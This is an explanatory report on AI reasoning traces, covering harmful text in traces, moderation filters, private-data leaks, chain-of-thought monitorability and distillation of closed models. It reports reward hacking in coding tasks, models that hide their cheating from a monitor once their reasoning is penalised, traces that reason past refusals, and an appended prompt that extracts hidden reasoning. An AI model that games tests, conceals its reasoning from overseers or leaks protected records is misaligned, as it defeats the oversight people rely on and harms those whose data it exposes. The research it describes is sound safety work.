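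Such a user may gain little from this trace, because its methods are general and a newspaper article about hacking would name most of them. A stronger model given a more technical request might write something more useful before it stopped.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a milder kind of case, in which a user asks how to reword academic articles so that plagiarism checkers miss the copying. R1's trace identifies the problem early and plans an answer about honest paraphrasing instead. But it also mentions some ordinary rewriting techniques, which a strict judge could count as help. The researchers do not report how many of the harmful traces were of this kind, so their rates may include many harmless ones.

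### Two benchmarks from 2026

Later researchers have built larger collections of graded traces, mainly to test moderation tools. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, some of them harmful and some taken from ordinary conversations. Four small models replied to them: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and a copy of each edited to suppress refusals. Three larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5, then judged each prompt, trace and answer by majority vote.

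Among the 5,000 replies that had both a trace and an answer, the judges found 46% of traces and 45% of answers unsafe. These totals are little evidence about ordinary models because they combine all four models, including two edited ones. An edited model complies in both the trace and the answer, which would narrow any gap between them. Wu and colleagues still show that the old pattern persists. When asked how to get around a drug test, the unedited Qwen3-8B outlines strategies in its trace and then refuses in its answer.

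*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,018 traces from four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two of them distilled from R1. It gives each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels for its role in moving the model towards or away from harm. Eight trained people labelled 691 sentences to settle the definitions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set. Of all the sentences, 68.9% were harmful, 8.5% moved towards safety and 22.6% were neutral.

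This is not a rate for traces in general, because the researchers chose only traces that earlier judges had marked harmful or partly harmful. It also overstates how much of the text is dangerous to read, because the harmful labels cover sentences in which the model reasons its way out of refusing or concludes that the user must have a good motive. A reader can do nothing with those sentences, though they matter a great deal to someone monitoring the model.

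Kakkar and colleagues found that the meaning of a sentence depends on what follows it. They label a statement that an activity is illegal as a warning if the model then refuses, and as a show of caution if it complies. This matters to deployers because a filter that checks a trace while the model is still writing would have to judge the sentence before the model had refused or complied.

### How well filters work on traces

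OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss allows for showing traces after filtering, so it matters whether filters work on traces. Most moderation tools were trained on questions and answers, which are short and usually take one position. A trace may be many times longer and switch between positions.

In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how well moderation tools detect harmful text in models' answers and in their reasoning traces. They collected 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models, and three safety experts labelled them. They scored each tool by F1, which is high only if a tool catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms. Every tool did worse on traces than on answers. On text from xAI's Grok-3, Llama Guard 4 scored 44.7% for answers and 29.3% for traces, and OpenAI's moderation service scored 57.9% and 52.3%.

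The researchers then trained their own classifier, also named ReasoningShield, on 7,000 traces. On traces from open models, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 91.8%, against 56.2% for Llama Guard 4 and 76.0% for GPT-4o. People labelled the test set, which makes the result firmer than one in which models grade other models. But these traces came from the same four open models as the training examples. On traces from the commercial models, which were not used in its training, the classifier scored 81.4%.

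ReasoningShield's lead over GPT-4o also depends on the instructions GPT-4o is given. GPT-4o scored 76.0% with Llama Guard's standard instructions, but 87.8% with the instructions Li and colleagues had written for traces, four points behind their own model. A deployer could therefore get much of the improvement by telling a general model what to look for in a trace, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accepts such instructions. ReasoningShield's main advantage is its small size. Its smallest version needs 2.3 GB of graphics memory, which would suit a deployer with modest hardware.

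A year later, Wu and colleagues tested 18 moderation models on their benchmark, though not ReasoningShield. These are the F1 scores for some of the better-known ones:

| Classifier | Answers | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B (Alibaba) | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 83.6% | 75.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 62.9% | 50.7% |
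| Average of all 18 | 70.5% | 66.3% |

Traces were still harder than answers, but the difference had shrunk to two points for the best tools. The choice of tool now matters far more than whether it reads traces or answers.

Even the best classifier, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 13.7% of the unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of the safe ones. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 traces in some application are harmful, and that these error rates hold there. The classifier would catch 86 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 1,560 harmless traces. False alarms matter less here than in most uses, because the application can drop the trace and still show the answer. The 14 missed traces are a more serious problem, and whether they are acceptable depends on what the application is for.

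Some users will also try to evade the filter. When a prompt disguised its request in a cipher or a similar code, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's score on traces fell to 38.9% and gpt-oss-safeguard's to 3.7%.

Removing only the unsafe passage and showing the rest would be harder still. Wu and colleagues checked whether the classifiers' explanations pointed to the text that made a trace unsafe, and the best classifier scored 14.9%. The score counts shared words, so a classifier can score low even if it describes the passage correctly in different words. When Li and colleagues had people check ReasoningShield's explanations for 120 risky traces, the explanations identified the right evidence 89.2% of the time. But if two-thirds of the sentences in a harmful trace contribute to the harm, as in HarmThoughts, a deployer might as well drop the whole trace.

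### Private records in the trace

A filter for harmful text would not catch private data such as a patient's diagnosis. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) studied how reasoning models handle this kind of data when they act as personal assistants. The researchers invented 20 people with 26 facts about each, including age and health conditions, and put the models in eight situations, such as booking a table at a restaurant. In each case, the question was whether the assistant should share a particular fact. The researchers told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real values.

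The models mostly ignored this. R1 used a placeholder in 5.4% of its traces and at least one real value in 49.5%. The seven other reasoning models used placeholders in about 1% of traces or fewer, and real values in 19.1% to 78.0%. The researchers examined 100 of the leaks in traces by hand and found that in about three-quarters of them the model had simply repeated the fact it was reasoning about, such as someone's age when deciding whether a restaurant needs to know it.

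When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of traces with private data rose by about 12 percentage points on average, but the answers revealed less private data.

These results are not strong evidence against showing the trace to end users, because the private data in these tests, such as age, is the user's own, and seeing it does them no harm. The danger is that the trace also reaches the restaurant, the host's records or a member of staff who reads the deployer's logs.

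Whether to show users the reasoning matters more when the assistant holds other people's data. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested this with Apertus, an open Swiss model, and five other open model families. Four of the six can reason before answering. In each test, the operator's instructions contained invented records for three people, including the logged-in user, and told the model not to share anyone else's data with that user. The settings included a hospital, a tax office and a health insurer, and the requests were in six languages.

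In one test, a patient gives a wrong social security number for another patient and asks the hospital's assistant to correct it. With its reasoning off, the smaller Apertus model replies that it cannot confirm or correct the information, then gives the right number. With its reasoning on, it concludes that it must politely refuse, and does so, but it also writes the right number in the trace, where anyone who could read the trace would see it.

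Across the models that can reason, protected data appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B cut leaks in the answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked in the trace, the answer or both. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked in its answers but exposed records in half of its replies. Google's Gemma 4 did best, with 16% for the smaller version and 3% for the larger. Even when questions had nothing to do with personal information, Olmo 3 7B Think wrote out protected records in up to 32% of its replies.

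Otroshi Shahreza counted these leaks with a program that searched for the identifiers, so the figures do not depend on a model to classify what is private. If anything, they are low, because they exclude any diagnosis the user had already named in the question.

Adding a rule against repeating personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model. Green and colleagues found a similar result with placeholders a year earlier. Deployers apparently cannot fix this by adding an instruction, and Otroshi Shahreza, citing recent work by Haritz Puerto and others, suggests that it may take dedicated training.

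A trace can also expose a sensitive conclusion that no record states. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines assistants that reach such conclusions by combining scattered facts. In its tests of four models on 1,000 cases each, turning reasoning on cut the share of answers that leaked the conclusion from 89.4% to 81.4%. In some cases where the answer did not leak the conclusion, the trace still contained it.

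These studies don't measure how often the deployer's own instructions leak. Otroshi Shahreza counted leaked records but not leaked rules, and OpenAI's example of the forbidden number 5 remains the clearest demonstration that rules can leak too. Rules, like a person's age, probably end up in the trace because the model is reasoning about them. If so, telling it to keep its instructions out of the trace is unlikely to work any better than telling it to keep personal data out.

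### Leaks that hiding the trace does not stop

Some of this information reaches the user even when the application doesn't display the trace. Green and colleagues found that models continued reasoning in the answer in 5.6% of outputs on average, and R1 did so in 6.0%. In one of their examples, R1 uses the placeholder correctly and refuses to give the user's age, but then starts reasoning again in the answer and states the age.

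An outsider can also ask for the trace. The researchers added an instruction to the end of the prompt to repeat any text beginning the way the model's reasoning usually begins. In 24.7% of cases, this extracted at least one private fact that a similar attack on the system prompt had not.

Refusals can also reveal private information. Otroshi Shahreza had users ask whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not, and it mostly answered "no" for the remaining people without one. To someone who knew this, a refusal would be substantial evidence of a diagnosis. The model had checked the record in its trace before deciding how to reply, but hiding the trace would not have hidden the pattern of refusals.

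Assistants that keep old traces in the conversation, as DeepSeek's V4 requires after a tool call and Qwen3.8 does by default, can also repeat private data that has been deleted from the prompt. Otroshi Shahreza removed another person's record from the prompt after the first reply, left it in the earlier reasoning, and asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and the smaller Apertus model in 2 of 22. The other models almost never did. The numbers are small, but a deployer that deletes a record from the prompt should also delete the traces that mention it.

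Green and colleagues let models reason, replaced every private value in the trace with a placeholder, and then had the models write their answers. The answers became 3 points more private on average, but the models were 8 points less likely to share facts they should have shared. The models seem to rely partly on the real values in the trace when they write their answers.

A deployer could instead turn the reasoning off, as many Qwen models allow. Jiang and colleagues forced R1 models to begin with an empty trace, which made the replies safer than any other method they tried that needed no further training. Reasoning reduced leaks of private data in Qwen3-8B's answers but increased them in the smaller Apertus model's, from 69% to 79%. A deployer would therefore have to test its own model, and turning the reasoning off would lose whatever it adds to the quality of the answers.

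The safest course is to keep other people's sensitive records away from the model, because it can disclose them even when it produces no reasoning trace. With its reasoning off, Apertus disclosed the record in about 95% of cases when users asked it to correct a wrong value. Otroshi Shahreza concludes that such records should not be in the prompt without proper safeguards, and that developers should treat the trace as possibly sensitive output.

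### Large models and real users

The full R1, from January 2025, is the largest model tested in the safety studies. The 2026 studies by Kakkar, Wu and Otroshi Shahreza tested models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, so they left out the largest open models of that year, such as DeepSeek's V4 and the largest version of Qwen3.8. Wu and colleagues used a larger model, Kimi-K2.5, to grade traces. Otroshi Shahreza used gpt-oss-120b to check results but did not test that model's own traces. None of these studies therefore measured the problem OpenAI warned about with gpt-oss.

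Results for the large models are hard to predict. Within the R1 family, safety improved with size, and the larger Gemma 4 exposed far fewer records than the smaller one. But Zhou and colleagues found that when reasoning models gave harmful answers, those answers were more useful to the person asking than harmful answers from comparable models without reasoning. A large model might write harmful traces less often, but the ones it does write might be more harmful.

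The studies also measured what the traces contained, not whether it led to harm. The harmful prompts were written to provoke bad replies, and all the records were invented. None of the researchers tracked what people did after reading a harmful trace, or compared them with people who had only a refusal and a search engine. Ordinary users seldom write such prompts, so the rates in a normal application should be much lower than those in the tables. Leaked records are the exception, because an assistant that has private records in its prompt may expose them in reply to a harmless question.

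## OpenAI's policy of leaving reasoning untrained so that it can be monitored

A developer could try to remove harmful text from reasoning traces by training the model not to write it. OpenAI has chosen not to, and briefly explained why when it announced o1 in 2024. Monitoring depends on traces that show the model's actual reasoning, and training them to look acceptable may remove the signs of misconduct without removing the misconduct. OpenAI hides the untrained traces because they may contain text unfit for users.

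OpenAI has run experiments on what reasoning traces reveal and on what happens when training penalises them. Outside studies of R1 and other open models found plenty of harmful text in traces, but none of them measured the traces of an OpenAI model. A developer could accept all of this evidence and still choose to train the trace or show it to users.

### What a monitor gains from the trace

Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect what the model is doing or about to do. The reader is usually another language model, because there is too much text for people to read.

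The clearest measurement comes from a coding experiment that Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. OpenAI was training a model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, and rewarded it when its programs passed a set of tests. The model found two ways to pass without doing the work, and both spread to nearly every task. The researchers asked GPT-4o to look for this cheating. It caught 60% of cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning trace, where the model often stated its plan explicitly ("Let's hack"). GPT-4o was much weaker than the model it monitored, which is encouraging for the prospect of supervising systems more capable than their monitors.

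The researchers could calculate these percentages only because both tricks were crude enough to find afterwards with a simple text search. The 95% is therefore weak evidence about cheating that nobody has identified.

OpenAI widened the test in December 2025 with *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which used 13 evaluations in 24 settings. In each, a monitor had to work out something about another model's behaviour, such as whether it had relied on a hint. Monitors did better in almost every setting when they read the trace than when they read only the actions and answers. Longer traces also helped. Monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model bends its reasoning to please the user. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", monitors learned more if they could read the new traces as well as the replies.

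*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), offers an explanation for these results. The group came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They point out that a standard language model can do only a limited amount of work between one token and the next. To carry out a long series of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on a hard enough task the trace serves as its working memory. On easier tasks the model may tend to write out its reasoning without needing to, and that tendency can change.

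The group acknowledges that the argument has limits. On hard tasks, some of the reasoning must pass through the trace, but the part that would reveal misbehavior may not, and people may not understand the text. Some harmful acts may also need little reasoning.

### What happened when training penalised the trace

The main evidence for leaving reasoning traces untrained comes from a second experiment by Baker and colleagues. They trained a less advanced model on coding tasks that were easy to cheat on. In one version, they lowered the reward whenever GPT-4o found signs of cheating in the trace. At first, the penalized model solved more tasks than a model trained without the penalty and cheated no more often. With further training, it still cheated less often than the other model, but GPT-4o noticed almost none of the remaining cheating because the model had stopped mentioning it in its traces.

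OpenAI's summary of the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), recommends against strong training pressure on traces and advises "extreme caution" even with light pressure. This advice goes somewhat further than the experiment, which covered one kind of task and a monitor that could read only the trace. A monitor that also read the code would probably have caught some of what GPT-4o missed. But the advice seems sensible simply because developers cannot easily tell when a trace has stopped being informative.

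A developer that follows the advice also gives up some performance and good behaviour now to keep the traces useful later, a sacrifice Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". Korbak and colleagues are less categorical and think a developer might be justified in training the reasoning directly if this made the model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor.

### gpt-oss as a test of the argument

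Baker and colleagues note that companies wanting to show their traces to users have a motive to train away harmful passages, such as those a model writes before it refuses a request. They suggest showing users a summary instead, which leaves the trace as it is.

Summaries solve the problem for end users, but that is no reason to withhold raw traces from deployers. OpenAI left gpt-oss's reasoning traces untrained so that they could be monitored, and it still gave deployers access to them. In the model card, OpenAI writes that it hopes developers will build their own monitoring systems and researchers will study the traces.

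The monitoring argument is therefore a much better reason to filter what end users see than to keep the reasoning secret. If anything, it is a reason to give deployers the traces, since a company that builds an assistant on gpt-oss can check the assistant's reasoning for signs of trouble, whereas one that uses o4-mini has to rely on OpenAI to do so.

Hiding the traces also limits researchers. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other developers in December 2025, it used three that give access to the full trace: an older Claude model, a small model distilled from R1, and Kimi K2 Thinking. In 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release and could read its traces on two of the three days of testing. Apollo had not had access to the traces of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, so it had to use GPT-5.5 instead to compare how often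 Astra and an earlier model mentioned being tested.

### Would display lead developers to polish traces?

Defenders of hiding reasoning can reply that developers will soon start training traces that the public can see. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should make traces visible so that users could report problems. They feared that this "could backfire", because embarrassing passages and legal risks would push developers to make the traces "look safe". They made no recommendation.

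Training could also affect the trace indirectly. Developers often ask people to rate a model's replies and then train the model towards the replies they prefer. If the raters can see the trace, an ugly one may lower their opinion of a good answer. The model would then learn from their reaction to the trace, even though nobody intended to train the trace.

The reply is plausible, but the position paper cites no case of it happening. The closest case is DeepSeek, which trained R1 to write more readably than R1-Zero, but that is mild pressure towards clear language, which may even help a monitor. When DeepSeek's application displayed forbidden political text, reporters saw it use a filter as the remedy.

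The pressure also depends on who displays the text. If ChatGPT showed raw traces, complaints would go to OpenAI. If a deployer ignored OpenAI's advice and showed gpt-oss's raw traces, many of the complaints would go to the deployer, which cannot change how OpenAI trains its next model. So the reply is a fair reason for OpenAI to keep raw traces out of ChatGPT, but a weaker reason to withhold them from paying developers.

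### Graders that saw the traces by accident

A trace hidden from customers may still be visible to the developer's own training software. During reinforcement learning, language models called graders score the record of what the model did, and the score feeds into the reward. If the record includes the trace, a grader may lower the score because of what the model wrote there. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its graders had been able to read traces.

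*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's account. Redwood had read an early draft at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI had built an automated system to detect such mistakes, and it found the accidental grading by running that system over its earlier training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

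OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little damage. Showing graders the traces made no easily measured difference to their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed about the same throughout the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a sister model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its monitorability unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the news had caused him. He thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the graders had trained a model to leave out rare but alarming remarks, such as a mention of goals its developers would reject. Losing remarks that rare would barely change an average score. He also noted that OpenAI does not disclose how much training it does, so outsiders cannot tell whether 1.5% of it is a small amount.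 He thought the case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the part of training that sets rewards. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6.

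OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold raw traces from their customers, and neither kept them entirely out of training. Redwood Research thinks two indirect influences may well matter more than direct grading of the traces. Developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, which may pass on old habits, and training a model's answers can change how it writes its traces. "Untrained" therefore describes a developer's intention, and outsiders have to trust the developer's account of how far it succeeded. This is also true of gpt-oss, because outsiders can read its traces but can't tell from the weights which graders had access to them.

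### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning traces, such as using only lowercase letters. The 13 models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. OpenAI took this as a sign that models would also struggle to disguise their reasoning. It repeated its commitment not to train traces directly and promised to report compliance rates for future models.

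OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

This ability might make traces easier to show to users. Instructions to keep personal data out of the reasoning made no significant difference in Otroshi Shahreza's tests of open models, but a model like Astra could presumably follow them and also keep a deployer's confidential rules out of the trace. The trace would then be more suitable for users but less useful for monitoring.

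Astra's traces were also often shorter, and sometimes almost empty. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to the shorter traces. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap with Sol closed. Astra can also do much more without any trace, which weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in writing.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better behaved. It reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the fall in monitorability makes this comparison harder to interpret, because a monitor that can detect less will flag less. That fall probably does not account for the whole difference, because many serious acts, such as deleting data, are visible in a model's actions, and monitors given only actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

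OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of reasoning traces caused the drop in monitorability. If so, monitorability fell even though OpenAI followed its policy of leaving reasoning untrained.

Others suspected the model's design, which uses recurrent depth. The model passes its data through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token, so more of the work happens outside the trace. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of apparently crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra than about rivals who might take the technique further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might become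 harder for other reasons. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the design did not cause the rise in Astra's control over its traces.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all signed the 2025 position paper. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes their open letter, in which they urge developers not to make changes that further reduce monitorability while still relying on it for safety. The three believe OpenAI dismissed them for pressing this point. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

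A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), gives the critics some support. It found that some design changes and better initial training help models reason without a trace, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over the trace. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect monitorability to decline as models become more intelligent.

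In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises Astra's safety tests, had already called for ways of checking a model's behaviour that do not depend on its reasoning trace. In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new evidence that its models behave well outside training, but it did not specify the limit.

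## Distillation: hiding reasoning from rivals when open models publish theirs

Because OpenAI leaves its models' reasoning traces untrained, it has a reason to hide them from end users, but little reason to hide them from the developers who pay for its models. Distillation gives it a reason to hide them from developers too, as Kevin Weil acknowledged in 2025, because any paying developer could be a rival. Since then, more free traces have become available. Anyone can generate them with a strong open-weight model, and DeepSeek expressly allows people to train on R1's. Closed developers therefore gain from hiding theirs only if rivals can learn much more from traces than from answers and if the closed models are still ahead of the open ones.

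### What a student learns from a trace

In distillation, one model, the student, trains on text written by another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher a large set of questions and saves the replies. The developer then has the student predict each reply one token at a time and adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's wording more likely.

Suppose one of the questions is how many days lie between 20 February and 5 March 2028. If the developer has only the answer, the student model is trained to output "14" almost immediately after the question, from text that doesn't mention leap years. If the developer also has the trace, the student is trained to add up the days, recheck the total and test whether 2028 is divisible by 4. It can use those steps for other dates, and it can write them out before answering instead of producing the result in one step.

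Let x be the question, t the trace and y the answer, and let p be the probability that the student gives to a text. Training on answers alone minimises −log p(y | x). Training on traces and answers minimises −log p(t, y | x), which equals −log p(t | x) − log p(y | x, t). The student then learns both to write the trace and to draw the answer from it. Drawing the answer from the trace is usually much easier than guessing it from the question.

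*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that students trained on traces may also copy a teacher's long and unnecessary reasoning. The answers still matter, because in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), students trained only on a teacher's reasoning about how to summarise a text often carried on reasoning when asked for a summary. The researchers avoided this by keeping the ordinary request for a summary in the training examples.

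### Traces, summaries and answers compared

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much more a student model learns from traces. They used R1 as the teacher because its traces are available, and trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on different parts of its replies to 10,000 questions. The table gives their scores on JEEBench, a set of problems from India's engineering entrance exam, and MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

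| Training text | Qwen, JEEBench | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 42.1% |
| Answers | 21.6% | 61.0% | 17.2% | 44.0% |
| Summaries and answers | 24.0% | 63.0% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Traces and answers | 43.7% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 59.6% |

Training on answers alone made Qwen perform worse than before. Adding summaries recovered only about two points, while full traces raised its JEEBench score to 15 points above where it started. The traces hardly helped Qwen on MATH500. The researchers suspect this is because its developer had already tuned it for that test. On a programming test, the traces raised Qwen's score from 28.9% to 33.2% but lowered Llama's from 13.1% to 9.8%.

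Zhang and colleagues also tried a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Training Qwen on its answers alone left Qwen's JEEBench score almost unchanged, at 27.6%. Training on the answers together with OpenAI's own summaries cut the score to 1.6%. A drop that large suggests that something went wrong in training beyond a lack of useful material. The researchers do not know whether OpenAI writes its summaries to hinder copying, but a rival that trained on what OpenAI's interface returns would have gained nothing on this test.

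So closed developers are right that a raw trace is much more useful to a rival than a summary. But the study's main purpose was to show that rivals can use the text closed products do return to create useful substitutes for the hidden traces.

The students were small, did not reason at length beforehand, and saw only 10,000 examples. These results are therefore a poor guide to how much a laboratory that already has a strong reasoning model would gain from another company's traces.

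### The traces anyone can download

DeepSeek's six distilled models show what a developer can do with R1's traces on a larger scale. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 91.6% for R1. The Qwen model in the table that was not trained on traces scored ten points lower than the small model, despite having almost five times as many parameters. The small model fell much further behind R1 on harder tests, scoring 32.6% against 87.1% on JEEBench and 27.6% against 74.9% on the programming test. DeepSeek reports that its two largest distilled models matched o1-mini, so the size of the distilled model evidently matters a great deal.

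A developer can get R1's reasoning traces without running the model. OpenThoughts-114k, a public dataset, contains about 114,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic, each with a trace and an answer from R1. A later version, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples. Zhang and colleagues drew their 10,000 questions from OpenThoughts-114k, so a rival could reproduce the most successful setup in their table without querying a closed model.

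These traces are useful only if a strong model wrote them. Qwen's JEEBench score fell from 28.3% to 19.7% when the researchers trained it on traces from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model. But R1 is strong enough to make some closed models' traces redundant in the subjects tested. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which came out more than a year later, on JEEBench and the programming test, and practically tied with it on MATH500.

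### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each accused others of distilling their models without permission. They did not object to distillation itself. Google Cloud offers it as a service, and Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models.

Google's account is the most directly about reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google inferred from the range of questions that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the traces. It attributes such attempts to private companies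 and researchers around the world, without naming any.

In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, also on 12 February, OpenAI named DeepSeek and described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on its own capabilities and those of other American laboratories. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI believed DeepSeek was doing this to train the next generation of R1. The News, which quotes more of the memo, reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions and had written code to collect "outputs for distillation". The passages it quotes do not mention reasoning traces. Ordinary requests to OpenAI's models would have given DeepSeek only answers and perhaps summaries.

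The most detailed charge followed on 23 February, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
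| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis and vision, then Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Reasoning traces played a limited part in this. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a reply it had already finished, so the result looks like a trace but was written after the fact. Moonshot tried to reconstruct the real traces only in a later phase, and Anthropic does not report how many of its 3.4 million exchanges came from that phase. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of all the exchanges, and Anthropic describes no attempt by MiniMax to get at Claude's reasoning.

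Hiding the raw trace would therefore have done little against most of what Anthropic complains about. A coding agent's visible actions already show many of its steps, such as which file it opened, what it changed, and what it tried after a test failed. A model can also grade answers without giving any reasoning, and DeepSeek could use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a laboratory with high confidence, using internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check this evidence because Anthropic did not publish the records.

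DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (Babu) reports that none of the three laboratories immediately responded to Anthropic's charges either. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction online, where people recalled that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries for training. This may weaken Anthropic's claim to sympathy, but it doesn't affect whether the exchanges took place.

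Anthropic's claim that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models is harder to accept, because the company gave no measurement to support it. Even *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security opinion piece that calls for sanctions on the three laboratories, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improved the student model.

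### What a four-month lead protects

Hiding a closed model's reasoning traces still protects whatever that model does better than open models, for as long as it does it better. Rivals can get open models' traces for free, but can learn from them only what open models can do.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

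In late April 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days apart, and K2.6 scored 151.6 to GPT-5.5's 158.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. A company that wanted a teacher model in April could download K2.6, which was roughly at the level of the best closed models five months earlier, and generate as many reasoning traces as it could afford. It could not get GPT-5.5's traces. Epoch's margins of error for K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, so the gap between any two models is less certain than the average gap.

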